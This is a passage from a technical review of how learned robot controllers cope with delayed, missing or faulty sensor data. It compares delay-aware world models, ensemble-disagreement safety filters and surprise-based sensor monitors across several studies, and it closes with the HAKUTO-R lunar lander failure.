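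Karamzade and colleagues tested the method on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, delaying each observation by a random 0 to 20 steps. They compared it with DCAC and Encoding, two methods that assume each observation reveals the full state (which is true in these tasks), and with Stack-Dreamer, which gives an ordinary Dreamer agent all recent observations in one block, with zeros for the missing ones. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

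| Task | DCAC | Encoding | Stack-Dreamer | Delay-Aware Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |
| Humanoid standing up | 139,807 | 118,457 | 101,241 | 195,611 |
| Reacher | −6.6 | −7.2 | −6.7 | −7.1 |
| Swimmer | 34 | 118 | 348 | 350 |

Delay-Aware Dreamer was clearly the best on both humanoid tasks, but Encoding did best on HalfCheetah and Stack-Dreamer did best on Hopper. With delays of 0 to 10 steps, Delay-Aware Dreamer had led on HalfCheetah, 4,985 to 4,189. It may have lost that lead because its prediction errors accumulate over longer delays.

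Stack-Dreamer takes this position furthest by leaving the handling of delays entirely to training. It did well on Hopper and Swimmer but failed on the humanoids, which have many more sensor readings. Giving it information about which observations had arrived made no clear difference. Training alone wasn't enough on the harder tasks, and the agent did better when its designers built in a rule for handling late data.

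Karamzade and colleagues tested the filter-like rule without practice by training agents with no delays, then giving them delayed observations and the buffer. With delays of 0 to 20 steps, these agents' return on HalfCheetah was 1,384, less than half that of the agent trained with delays. On Humanoid it was 722, not far below the 856 achieved with practice, and on Swimmer and Reacher practice made no difference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rule. But every Dreamer agent gets some practice at acting without observations, because its policy learns from imagined sequences in which none arrive. That may be why these agents coped as well as they did.

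On the simulated manipulation tasks, an agent that waited for current data succeeded only at closing a drawer, even when delays were at most five steps. With delays of around ten steps and random noise added to the actions, it closed the drawer in 14% of attempts and never reached the target point. Delay-Aware Dreamer succeeded at both tasks in every attempt. The comparison puts the waiting agent at a disadvantage because Karamzade and colleagues chose the 50-step limit to make the delays matter, so many of its failures were probably timeouts. An agent that held the last value came much closer to Delay-Aware Dreamer. It succeeded 47% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, against 49% for Delay-Aware Dreamer, and 39% of the time at sliding a plate, against 47%. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

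### Robots with missing observations

In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) trained a memory network on demonstrations of manipulation tasks, replacing random observations with zeros. They then fine-tuned it on individual tasks with reinforcement learning. In the abstract, they report up to 80% of peak performance with half the observations available, but their detailed results support this only for closing a drawer. The table shows success rates on the other two tasks for the best-performing memory network and for a policy with no memory.

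| Task | Share of observations received | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 100% | 95% | 46% |
| | 80% | 45% | 24% |
| | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Press a handle | 100% | 82% | 39% |
| | 80% | 62% | 20% |
| | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 54% | 64% |
| | 80% | 58% | 55% |
| | 50% | 62% | 37% |

Memory clearly helps, but with half the observations missing, the robot fails at both tasks that require precision. This is poor compared with Freeman and colleagues' controller, which can swing up a pole with a tenth of its observations. The cart and pole is a much simpler system, and Noronha and Liang note that their fine-tuning was short. Another possible reason for the difference is that the pole controller received a prediction in place of each missing observation, while MEMBOT's network received zeros and had to infer the missing values.

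A robot can also keep working through gaps in its observations by planning far ahead. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to fill in hidden parts of demonstrated action sequences. At the start of a task, the robot plans nearly the whole episode. After every 12 actions, it takes a new observation, scores each remaining part of the plan against it, and regenerates the lowest-scoring 70%. If the observation is missing, the robot continues with its existing plan.

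On ten difficult simulated tasks, the policy's average success rate was 56% with every observation, 52% with 35% of them missing, and 51% with either 50% or 70% missing. With 70% missing, the robot would receive only about five observations of its surroundings in a 200-step episode. Zhuang and colleagues dropped observations only during testing, so the policy had not been trained with gaps. Two other policies that plan a few steps at a time succeeded only about 20% of the time with 35% missing. However, they had to hold still whenever an observation was missing, which may have hurt their performance as much as their short plans did.

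The objects in these tasks stay where they are unless the robot moves them, so an old plan is unusually safe to follow. A version of the policy that used only the initial observation succeeded 34% of the time. When Zhuang and colleagues made the targets or obstacles move, its success rate fell to 10%, while the full method reached 44% with every observation available. They did not test moving objects and missing observations together.

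The most convincing robot results come from a drone. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) combined the images from all its depth cameras into one panorama, with a mask marking which directions the cameras covered. They trained the policy with one to four cameras in random positions, then switched off one camera mid-flight in simulation. The remaining flights timed out.

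| Cameras at the start | All working: success | All working: crashes | One lost in flight: success | One lost in flight: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 13% | not run | not run |
| 2 | 87% | 9% | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 6% | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 92% | 5% |

A drone that lost one of three cameras did almost as well as one that had only two from the start (85% against 87%). The sudden loss itself therefore did very little harm, and most of the drop in performance came from the smaller view. The cameras never changed during a training flight, but the policy was trained with every number of cameras that a failure could leave.

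The real drone also behaved cautiously. In one flight, Rehberg and Alexis switched off a camera and simultaneously switched on another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned through about 180 degrees until the working camera faced its target, and flew on. Supporters of training on gaps hope for this behaviour. It required the mask, which marked exactly what the policy could not see, and a training reward for flying in directions the cameras covered, but no estimate of error.

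### When slow inference makes the data old

Many robots now must act on old observations even when every sensor works, because their controllers are slow. A vision-language-action model may take hundreds of milliseconds to process an image, so it outputs a *chunk* of future actions at once. The robot executes the end of the previous chunk while the model computes the next one. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) reports that the SmolVLA model took 405 milliseconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card, which is 20 steps at 50 commands a second. When the new chunk is ready, its first 20 actions are for moments that have already passed, so the robot starts with the 21st, which the model chose from an image that is now 20 steps old. The image is older still by the time the robot executes each later action in the chunk.

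The delay depends on the hardware. Agouzoul gives estimates for π0, a model from the same family as π0.5: one step on a fast consumer card, two on a computer small enough to ride on the robot, and 13 on a slow cloud server reached over a 4G network. Agouzoul then compared four remedies:

- *Real-time chunking* (RTC) keeps the actions that the robot will execute during the wait, and makes the rest of the new chunk continue smoothly from them. It needs no retraining.
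- *Training-time RTC* teaches the model to do this itself by simulating delays during training.
- *VLASH* trains the model to combine an old image with an estimate of where the robot itself will be when the new actions start.
- *A2C2* adds a small, fast network that reads the newest observation at every step and corrects the next action.

The table shows approximate success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

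| Method | No delay | 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC, practised on delays up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Training-time RTC, practised on delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, practised on delays up to 4 steps | 57–61% | 49% |
| VLASH, practised on delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 also did best on Kinetix, a set of fast two-dimensional physics tasks. With a delay of eight steps, it succeeded in over 90% of attempts, compared with less than 40% for the policy with no remedy for the delay.

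The two methods that held up best on LIBERO had information that a robot with a failed sensor would lack. A2C2 always read a current observation, so it can avoid staleness caused by slow computing but not by a dead camera. Agouzoul gave VLASH the robot's true future position and describes VLASH's scores as an upper bound. Training-time RTC had neither advantage and lost about half its success rate or more.

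Guo and Guo (2026), in *Action ControlNet*, are more optimistic about delay. They argue that an old image usually still shows the task correctly, so the main problem is joining the new chunk smoothly to the motion in progress. Their results on 50 simulated manipulation tasks fit this view. A delay of 15 steps lowered the success rate of a policy with no method for handling delay only from 80% to 70%, and training on delays raised it to 73%. A small add-on network that learns from the last few executed actions also reached 73%, though they attached it to a different base model from the one used for the competing methods.

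That argument is weaker when objects move by themselves. In *RAVEL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm grasp cubes from a moving conveyor belt and return table-tennis balls. They measured how old the image used for each action was, and ran 20 trials per method on each task.

| Method | Median age of image | Conveyor belt | Table tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 236 ms | 20% | 5% |
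| VLASH | 244 ms | 90% | 25% |
| RAVEL | 118 ms | 95% | 75% |

The untreated policy and VLASH worked from images of almost the same age, but VLASH grasped the cube more than four times as often. This strongly supports training on delays, because only VLASH is trained to act on old images. Table tennis needed fresher images as well, and RAVEL halved their age by finishing one action at a time and passing current images through a small, fast network. A cube on a belt probably moves much the same way each time, so a policy can learn to aim ahead of it, but each table-tennis ball arrives differently.

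### Longer and different gaps

These successes may not carry over to gaps unlike those in the controller's training. Random losses in training are poor preparation for a long failure. If each observation goes missing with a probability of one half, as in the hardest MEMBOT tests, the chance of losing all of a given 40 consecutive observations is about one in a trillion. At 20 images a second, a controller trained this way will essentially never experience a two-second camera failure. An engineer can add long gaps to the training, but must first anticipate them.

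The evidence on unfamiliar delays is mixed. Karamzade and colleagues trained agents on delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them on delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, and close to 10. Delay-Aware Dreamer did much better with the shorter delays and about as well with the longer ones, while Stack-Dreamer got sharply worse. None of these delays exceeded the longest in training, but the longer ones left the agents relying on old observations far more often. With random delays of 0 to 20 steps, at least one recent observation has usually arrived, so the newest is 13 or more steps old only about 0.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for delays of 10 to 20. Delay-Aware Dreamer therefore coped with staleness it had rarely met in training, though nobody tested it beyond 20 steps.

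Training-time RTC shows that the effect of the training delay range depends on the task. On Kinetix, versions trained on delays of up to 4, 8 or 15 steps performed almost identically, even at delays outside their training range. On LIBERO, both versions deteriorated badly at a delay of 20 steps, and the one trained on the wider range did worse. Training on long delays can also reduce performance at short ones. On Kinetix, VLASH trained on delays of up to 15 steps did better at long delays than a version trained on up to 4, but its success rate at short delays was nearly 10 percentage points lower.

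An undetected fault may be a bigger problem than a longer gap. In nearly all of these experiments, the software had information about which observations were missing or late. Delay-Aware Dreamer needs timestamps, and Rehberg and Alexis set the mask to zero when they disabled a camera. If a depth camera froze instead, its part of the mask would still mark the view as valid, and the drone might fly confidently into space that was empty in the last image. Training with staleness flags did not clearly help Suh and colleagues' policies when the wrist camera froze.

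### No warning when the controller is lost

A controller with no measure of uncertainty also can't signal that its estimate of its surroundings has become unreliable. For example, after many frames without a real image, the internal model in Freeman and colleagues' racing controller predicted a bend that did not exist, and the error lasted until the next real observation. The policy could not distinguish the predicted bend from a real one, and neither it nor the internal model produced a signal that a supervisor could have used to stop the car.

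Masked Generative Policy computes confidence scores that drop at sensible moments, such as when a basketball hoop starts to move. But the robot updates these scores only when it gets a new observation, so they stay the same during a gap even if the hoop has moved.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a well-trained controller may not need to warn anyone if it acts safely by itself, as the drone did when it stopped and turned. This argument is more plausible for reinforcement learning than for imitation learning. A drone that crashes in simulation loses reward and can learn to be careful, but a robot that copies demonstrations by people who could see everything has few examples of caution to learn from.

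The other reply is that engineers can measure how long a controller copes without data and stop the machine after that. Noronha and Liang suggest using their results similarly, to decide how reliable the sensors need to be for each task. Such a limit is easy to add and worth having, but it depends only on elapsed time or the share of missing data. Ten steps without data may be harmless when an arm is reaching towards a stationary cup, but far too many if someone has just knocked the cup. To treat these cases differently, the controller needs some signal that also depends on the situation.

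## The case for measuring disagreement between models

An *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately to make the same prediction, can provide an uncertainty estimate that depends on the situation as well as on elapsed time. Researchers who favour ensembles argue that the worst errors come from situations the model never learned, such as a full cup when every cup in training was empty. The models start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. They will agree where the data determine the answer but may disagree elsewhere, so a wide spread among their predictions is a sign that the data do not support any of them.

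### Two kinds of variance

In a *probabilistic ensemble*, each of the $B$ members outputs a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, $\bar\mu$, and its variance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The variance of a value drawn from a randomly chosen ensemble member is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The variance of the means is the disagreement between members, and it should shrink as they train on more data.

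Suppose a robot arm pushes a cup, and three models in an ensemble predict how far it will slide. Each model estimates a standard deviation of 0.3 cm for its own prediction.

| | Predicted means (cm) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup, common in training | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.31 cm |
| Full cup, never in training | 3.0, 5.0, 7.0 | 0.09 | 2.67 | 1.66 cm |

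If the full cup actually slides 2.5 cm, the second member's prediction of 5 cm is wrong by more than eight of its own standard deviations. The ensemble also predicts 5 cm, but its error is only one and a half of its own standard deviations. But the method depends on the members making different mistakes. If all three had predicted 5.0 cm for the full cup, the epistemic variance would have been zero.

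Disagreement is also better than prediction error at separating ignorance from noise. A screen of random static produces large prediction errors however long a model trains on it. As Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, the members of an ensemble eventually learn the same average for the static, so their disagreement falls even though none of them can predict the next frame.

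### From one step to many

Ensembles became a standard tool for learned control after *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). PETS chose actions by sending many sampled states through an ensemble of probabilistic networks, so that the planner could account for each plan's uncertainty.

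Over many steps, the spread depends heavily on what each member receives as its input. Suppose three members predict the lean of a falling pole, like the one in the Kalman filter example, by multiplying it at each step by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 respectively. The lean starts at 1. In one design, each member continues from its own last prediction, while in another, every member continues from the ensemble's average. The last column shows the error of the averaged prediction if the true multiplier is 1.2.

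| Steps | Spread, members run separately | Spread, members fed the average | Error, members fed the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.19 | 3.60 |
| 20 | 16.4 | 0.50 | 31.6 |

Feeding the members' average prediction back into each model erases their earlier differences at every step, so the spread measures only their disagreement about the latest step. Running the members separately lets their differences accumulate along with the error, but it takes more memory because each member needs its own copy of the predicted state.

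The number of ensemble members also matters. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that the usual five are too few for long predictions, because accumulating errors magnify any inaccuracy in the ensemble's uncertainty estimate. Its experiments used 100 members, which is feasible when the networks are small enough to run in parallel.

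### Penalising disagreement: RWM-U

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, trained policies for walking robots entirely from recorded data. Their world model, RWM-U, has a recurrent network with five small output networks, or *heads*, that each predict a mean and variance for the next observation. They train the policy inside this model in simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds of robot motion.

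A policy that trains inside a faulty model may learn movements that earn reward only because of the faults. RWM-U discourages this by subtracting the disagreement $u_t$ from the reward $r_t$:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda u_t.$$

The weight $\lambda$ made a large difference on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. With a weight of 0.2, policies earned high rewards inside the model, but the robots walked unstably and often collided with things. With a weight of 2.0, they stood still or barely moved. A weight of 1.0 produced stable walking. These results suggest that the disagreement marked places where the model was wrong, since taking it into account made the policies work on the real robots.

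With the best mixture of simulated and real data, the ANYmal D policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the policy that had collected the data and 0.88 for one trained in a carefully tuned simulator. That lead wasn't due to the penalty alone, because the data mixture also affected the score. The RWM-U policy scored 0.82 with simulated data alone and only 0.59 when real data made up 60% of the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of risky movements and failures in the real recordings.

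In a direct test of its predictions, the model received 32 real observations from an ANYmal D recording and then ran on its own output. Its prediction error grew, and a plot shows the disagreement following the error's trend.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code and found three features that limit what this disagreement can express:

- The five heads share so much of the network that 89% of each member's parameters are identical to every other member's. If the shared part loses some information about the robot's motion, no head can recover it, and the heads may agree on a wrong answer.
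- When the code predicts a long trajectory to evaluate the model, it feeds every head the ensemble average. Running the members separately brought the spread much closer to the error.
- The training loss pushes the aleatoric variance towards zero. It takes a random draw from each predicted distribution and squares its distance from the true value $y$. On average this equals $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is always smallest at $\sigma=0$. In Singh's test on synthetic data, the predicted noise was 22 times too small with this loss and about right with a standard likelihood loss.

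An engineer could fix all three without giving up on ensembles, though fully separate members would need about 3.5 times as many parameters.

### Shortening and discarding predictions

Disagreement can also determine how far ahead a model predicts. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied this to training world models. Early in training, a model's long predictions are mostly wrong, so learning from them wastes computing time. Their method ends a training prediction once the average disagreement passes a threshold, but never before the fourth step. They set the threshold at the end of a short warm-up period, based on the disagreement two steps ahead. As the model improves, the predictions grow longer without a schedule.

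The table shows their results for ANYmal D, using their own version of RWM-U.

| Length of training predictions | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Prediction steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Until disagreement is too high | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The method used 72% fewer prediction steps than training with a fixed prediction length of 32, and had the lowest error over 160 steps. But most of the reduction came from using shorter predictions, since a fixed length of eight used 66% fewer and was more accurate over 32 steps. Zymla and colleagues compared their method only with fixed lengths, so a simple schedule that gradually lengthened the predictions might have done as well.

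Liu and colleagues let each prediction run to its full length, then discard it if the models disagree too much at too many steps. They compare the disagreement at each step with the recent average for the same number of steps ahead, because disagreement normally grows as models predict further ahead and a fixed limit would penalise every long prediction. In a driving simulator, their agent travelled 502 metres per episode, against 391 for DreamerV3, but its crashes were more severe, with a crash intensity of 3,064 against 2,449. Their method also rewards the agent for exploring places where the models disagree, so neither difference is due to discarding alone.

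### Handing over control: UNISafe

RWM-U uses disagreement only to train the policy. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used it on a running robot. Their system, UNISafe, checks every action that another controller proposes, and replaces it if it looks dangerous or unfamiliar. One time step goes like this:

1. An RSSM turns the camera images into an estimate of the state.
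2. Five small networks, trained separately from the RSSM, predict the next state from the current one and the proposed action.
3. UNISafe measures their disagreement $u$ and computes a safety value for the predicted state.
4. If the disagreement is above a threshold $\epsilon$ or the safety value is too low, a fallback policy chooses the action instead.

The safety value comes from a margin that treats unfamiliar states as failures:

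$$\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}, \qquad V(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\}.$$

Here $z$ is the RSSM's state, $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and a prime marks the next step. The first margin, $\ell_{\text{known}}$, is negative in failures that appear in the training data, and the second is negative when disagreement exceeds the threshold. $V$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative $V$ means failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data.

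UNISafe measures disagreement about a movement, rather than just checking whether the predicted state looks familiar, because a state can look normal even when the movement that led to it is strange. In a car simulation, for example, the world model had no training data from inside a forbidden area. When it had to predict the car driving in, it predicted a jump to a safe place elsewhere. In a related test, a detector that examined only the states had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for disagreement.

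UNISafe measures disagreement with the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b f_b\Big)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(f_b).$$

$H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $f_b$ is the distribution that member $b$ predicts. The formula subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions from the spread of their mixture, leaving the part due to disagreement. In the cup example, it gives about 0.04 for the empty cup and 1.10 for the full one. But 1.10 is the maximum for three members (the logarithm of 3). The value would hardly change if the members' predictions moved ten times further apart, so it is more useful for flagging a possible error than for estimating its size.

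In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without letting the top block fall off. The table compares results with no filter, a filter trained only on known failures, and two versions of UNISafe.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
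| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Measuring disagreement between models prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary filter. The simpler variance measure prevented slightly more, but it intervened so often that the robot frequently didn't finish its task. Even the disagreement measure replaced more than a third of all actions, which would be hard to justify on a task where failure does little harm.

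On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the difference was larger. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell again in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe. They also describe a rule that makes the robot stop and wait for a person if even the fallback policy's action produces too much disagreement. The rule stopped the Jenga robot when images looked very different from those in training, but not when only the colour of the target block had changed.

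### Looking less far ahead: ELVIS

The controller in *ELVIS* uses an RSSM to compare many possible sequences of actions, and relies less on distant predictions when its estimates of their value disagree. Its ensemble consists of *critics*, networks that estimate how much future reward a state will lead to. It scores a plan by working backwards from the last predicted step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1} + \lambda_t\, G_{t+1}\big].$$

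Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\mu_{t+1}$ is the critics' average estimate for the next state, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. (This $\lambda_t$ is unrelated to RWM-U's penalty weight.) The score depends mostly on rewards predicted further ahead when $\lambda_t$ is close to 1, but the critics' estimate replaces those rewards as $\lambda_t$ approaches 0. Ignoring $\gamma$, a reward ten steps ahead keeps 60% of its weight if $\lambda_t$ stays at 0.95, but only 0.1% if it stays at 0.5.

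The controller lowers $\lambda_t$ when $\mu_t + \beta\sigma_t$ is high, where $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the critics' estimates and $\beta$ is a constant. Planning therefore becomes shorter when the critics disagree, but also when they all agree that a state is very good, so the signal does not measure disagreement alone.

The real-world test involved a robot arm spraying sand evenly over a surface. The controller worked from height maps made by an overhead camera, and dust left parts of each map blank. All the controllers had trained only in simulation. The table gives each controller's average over five trials.

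| Controller | Surface roughness | Highest to lowest point | Wasted sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS | 2.2 mm | 17.5 mm | 6.3% |
| Third Dreamer (memory, no planning) | 9.3 mm | 52.3 mm | 25.1% |
| TD-MPC2 (planning, no recurrent memory) | 16.3 mm | 69.6 mm | 47.2% |

TD-MPC2 beat Dreamer in simulation, but on the real machine it kept spraying one corner. Recurrent memory therefore seems important when parts of the view are missing. It is less clear how much disagreement contributes, because ELVIS also plans differently from Dreamer. In *ELVIS*, removing the uncertainty weighting greatly lowered the average score on 14 simulated tasks, but those tasks had no added occlusion, and the sand-spraying test did not include a version without the weighting.

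### What imagined predictions show about sensing gaps

Of the three systems, only ELVIS controlled a robot with observations missing, and its sensor kept running while parts of the view were missing. RWM-U trained its policies on imagined sequences, then used them to control walking with working sensors and without computing any disagreement. UNISafe learned its safety values from imagined sequences of up to 30 steps, but it received camera images throughout its tests.

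Imagined predictions are still relevant evidence, because an RSSM performs the same computation when it imagines as it does during a sensing gap. Seo and colleagues note that their imagined sequences use only the prior, since no observations are available. Li and colleagues' test on a recording is closer to a real gap, because the model stopped receiving observations and its predictions could still be compared with the true motion.

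The main difference between a recording and a real gap is how the actions are chosen. The recorded actions came from a controller that had current observations, but during a real gap the controller chooses actions using the estimate itself. An error in the estimate can then lead to a bad action, which may take the robot somewhere even less familiar. An imagined sequence also begins with the model correctly cut off from new data, whereas a frozen camera would keep sending it old images.

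There are two reasons to expect disagreement to rise during a gap. Small differences between the members accumulate when each continues from its own prediction, as with the falling pole. The predictions are also likely to drift into states with little training data, where the members are less likely to agree. Neither effect depends only on the length of the gap. Disagreement should shrink for the marble rolling into a bowl, but grow quickly for a cup that someone has just knocked, because slightly different estimates of its speed and friction soon lead to different predicted positions.

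Disagreement captures only part of the error, though. If someone moves the cup after the camera stops, every member still has the same old image and may predict that the cup is where it was. The aleatoric variance could cover this if people sometimes moved cups in the training data. A controller that has to act through a gap therefore needs both parts of the ensemble's variance, but three of the systems that use disagreement (RWM-U, UNISafe and Liu and colleagues' agent) act on the epistemic part alone. The predictions may also drift back towards familiar states, as the simulated car's did, so the members could agree more while the error grows.

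## The case for monitoring sensors and predictions while the controller runs

An ensemble compares models with each other, which can't show whether a camera has frozen or a gyroscope has developed an offset. Supporters of runtime monitoring argue that no training set can include every way a sensor may fail, so something outside the policy should decide at each time step whether to trust the sensor, the prediction or neither. The obvious signal is the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction. When it is large, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

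### Rejecting surprising sensors

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, built a monitor from the third Dreamer's own world model. At each step it computes the surprise, the divergence between the RSSM's posterior and its prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

The one-dimensional Kalman filter shows what this measures. Let $\nu = y - m^-$ be the *innovation*, the difference between the reading and the prediction. The filter's surprise is then

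$$\tfrac12\Big[-\ln(1-K) - K + K\,\frac{\nu^2}{P^- + r}\Big].$$

Only the last term depends on the reading. It compares the squared innovation with the variance the filter predicts. It also contains the gain $K$, so surprise stays small when the filter gives its sensor almost no weight, even if the reading is far off.

For a robot with several sensors, the monitor looks for the combination that surprises the model least:

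1. It computes the surprise for each sensor alone, with the others blanked out.
2. It sorts the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the sensors, it blanks them out one after another in that order, and computes the surprise each time.
4. It keeps the state estimate from the combination with the lowest surprise, and the policy acts on that.

With seven sensors, this takes at most 14 evaluations, while trying every combination would take more than a hundred. Zollicoffer and colleagues also blanked out random sensors during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

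The tests used two simulators, and the agent was not told which sensors had failed. In Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots steer around hazards, the monitored agent had three overlapping camera views and kept its score better than the other agents under noise, glare, flickering brightness and occlusion. In CARLA, a driving simulator, up to five sensors failed at once. An ordinary Dreamer agent often scored near zero or below as more sensors failed, while the monitored agent's score fell little. Under Gaussian noise, the monitored agent roughly matched an agent trained on that noise.

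Lagging frames were harder to handle. In these CARLA tests, a sensor reused old frames for several steps, much like a short freeze. Every agent got worse, though the monitored one kept a positive score. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also compares the shortcut above with a search through every combination. Both methods' performance declined almost steadily on all three driving tasks as the lag increased, so the surprise signal, rather than the shortcut, seems to be the problem.

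At least one sensor stayed intact in every test with several sensors. This makes the tests easier than real use, where darkness or a power fault can affect every camera on a robot. Several of the CARLA "sensors" are also overhead maps drawn by the simulator, and one of them contains all the available semantic information. A real car would have to work out much of that information from its own cameras, which may have failed.

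A rule that always prefers the least surprising combination of sensors might also discard evidence of a real hazard. If a pedestrian steps into the road and only the front camera shows them, that camera will be the most surprising sensor, and the rule might exclude it. Persistent surprise is better evidence of a fault than a single spike, but a car can't wait long to see whether the surprise persists.

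### Rejecting a single camera's images

An agent with one camera can fall back only on its own prediction. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore have the agent sort each image into one of three classes. It uses clean images directly and cleans up slightly noisy ones. It rejects badly corrupted images and continues from the prior, as it would in a sensing gap. When it accepts an image again, it realigns its memory with that image to correct the drift.

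In these experiments, the agent used reconstruction error rather than surprise to decide whether to reject an image. The world model reconstructed the image with its memory reset, and the agent rejected the image if the error was too large. On a four-lane driving task, this agent scored higher than an ordinary Dreamer agent and two other methods for handling noise. Corrupting a larger share of the images generally hurt performance more than corrupting each one more severely.

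Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried using surprise as the test and compared it with an image classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise. The table gives average scores when three quarters of the images were corrupted.

| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Occlusion | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
| Flickering brightness | −466 | 72 |
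| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The scores varied widely between runs, but the pattern supports monitoring. The classifier was much better on the noise it had trained on, but very poor on three of the four other kinds. Surprise was mediocre on all five kinds of noise.

None of the single-camera tests included delayed frames. The reconstruction test would probably not detect them, because it doesn't use the agent's memory and an old frame is still a normal image.

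### When the sensor is right and the prediction is wrong

Engineers have long used a simpler version of the surprise test with Kalman filters. They square the innovation, divide it by the variance the filter predicts, and reject the reading if the result is above 3.84. If the predicted variance is correct, a working sensor with Gaussian noise exceeds that limit only 5% of the time.

The test gives wrong results when the filter is overconfident. One filter in the falling-pole example used a growth factor of 1.0 when the true one was 1.1. The table shows how a correct reading would score with that filter after gaps of different lengths, using the prediction's average error and assuming the sensor returns with a noise variance of 0.01.

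| Steps without readings | Error of the prediction | Claimed variance | Score of a correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 0.22 | 149 |

After ten steps, the correct reading scores about 21 and the test rejects it. The filter then predicts again from its bad estimate, so the next reading scores even higher. After a gap of five or more steps, the filter typically rejects every correct reading that follows. Without the test, the first reading would have removed most of the error.

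A lunar lander crashed after a similar mistake. The Japanese company ispace (2023) analysed the flight data from its HAKUTO-R Mission 1, which tried to land on 26 April 2023. On the way to the landing site, the lander passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it was much further from the lander's own estimate than the software allowed, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on.

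The lander kept relying on its altitude estimate. It completed the planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was then zero, but it was about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the surface.

The filter that blocked the altimeter's readings was conventional flight software, which ispace had included to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. The company changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A learned monitor could fail in the same way if its world model was trained only on gentler terrain.

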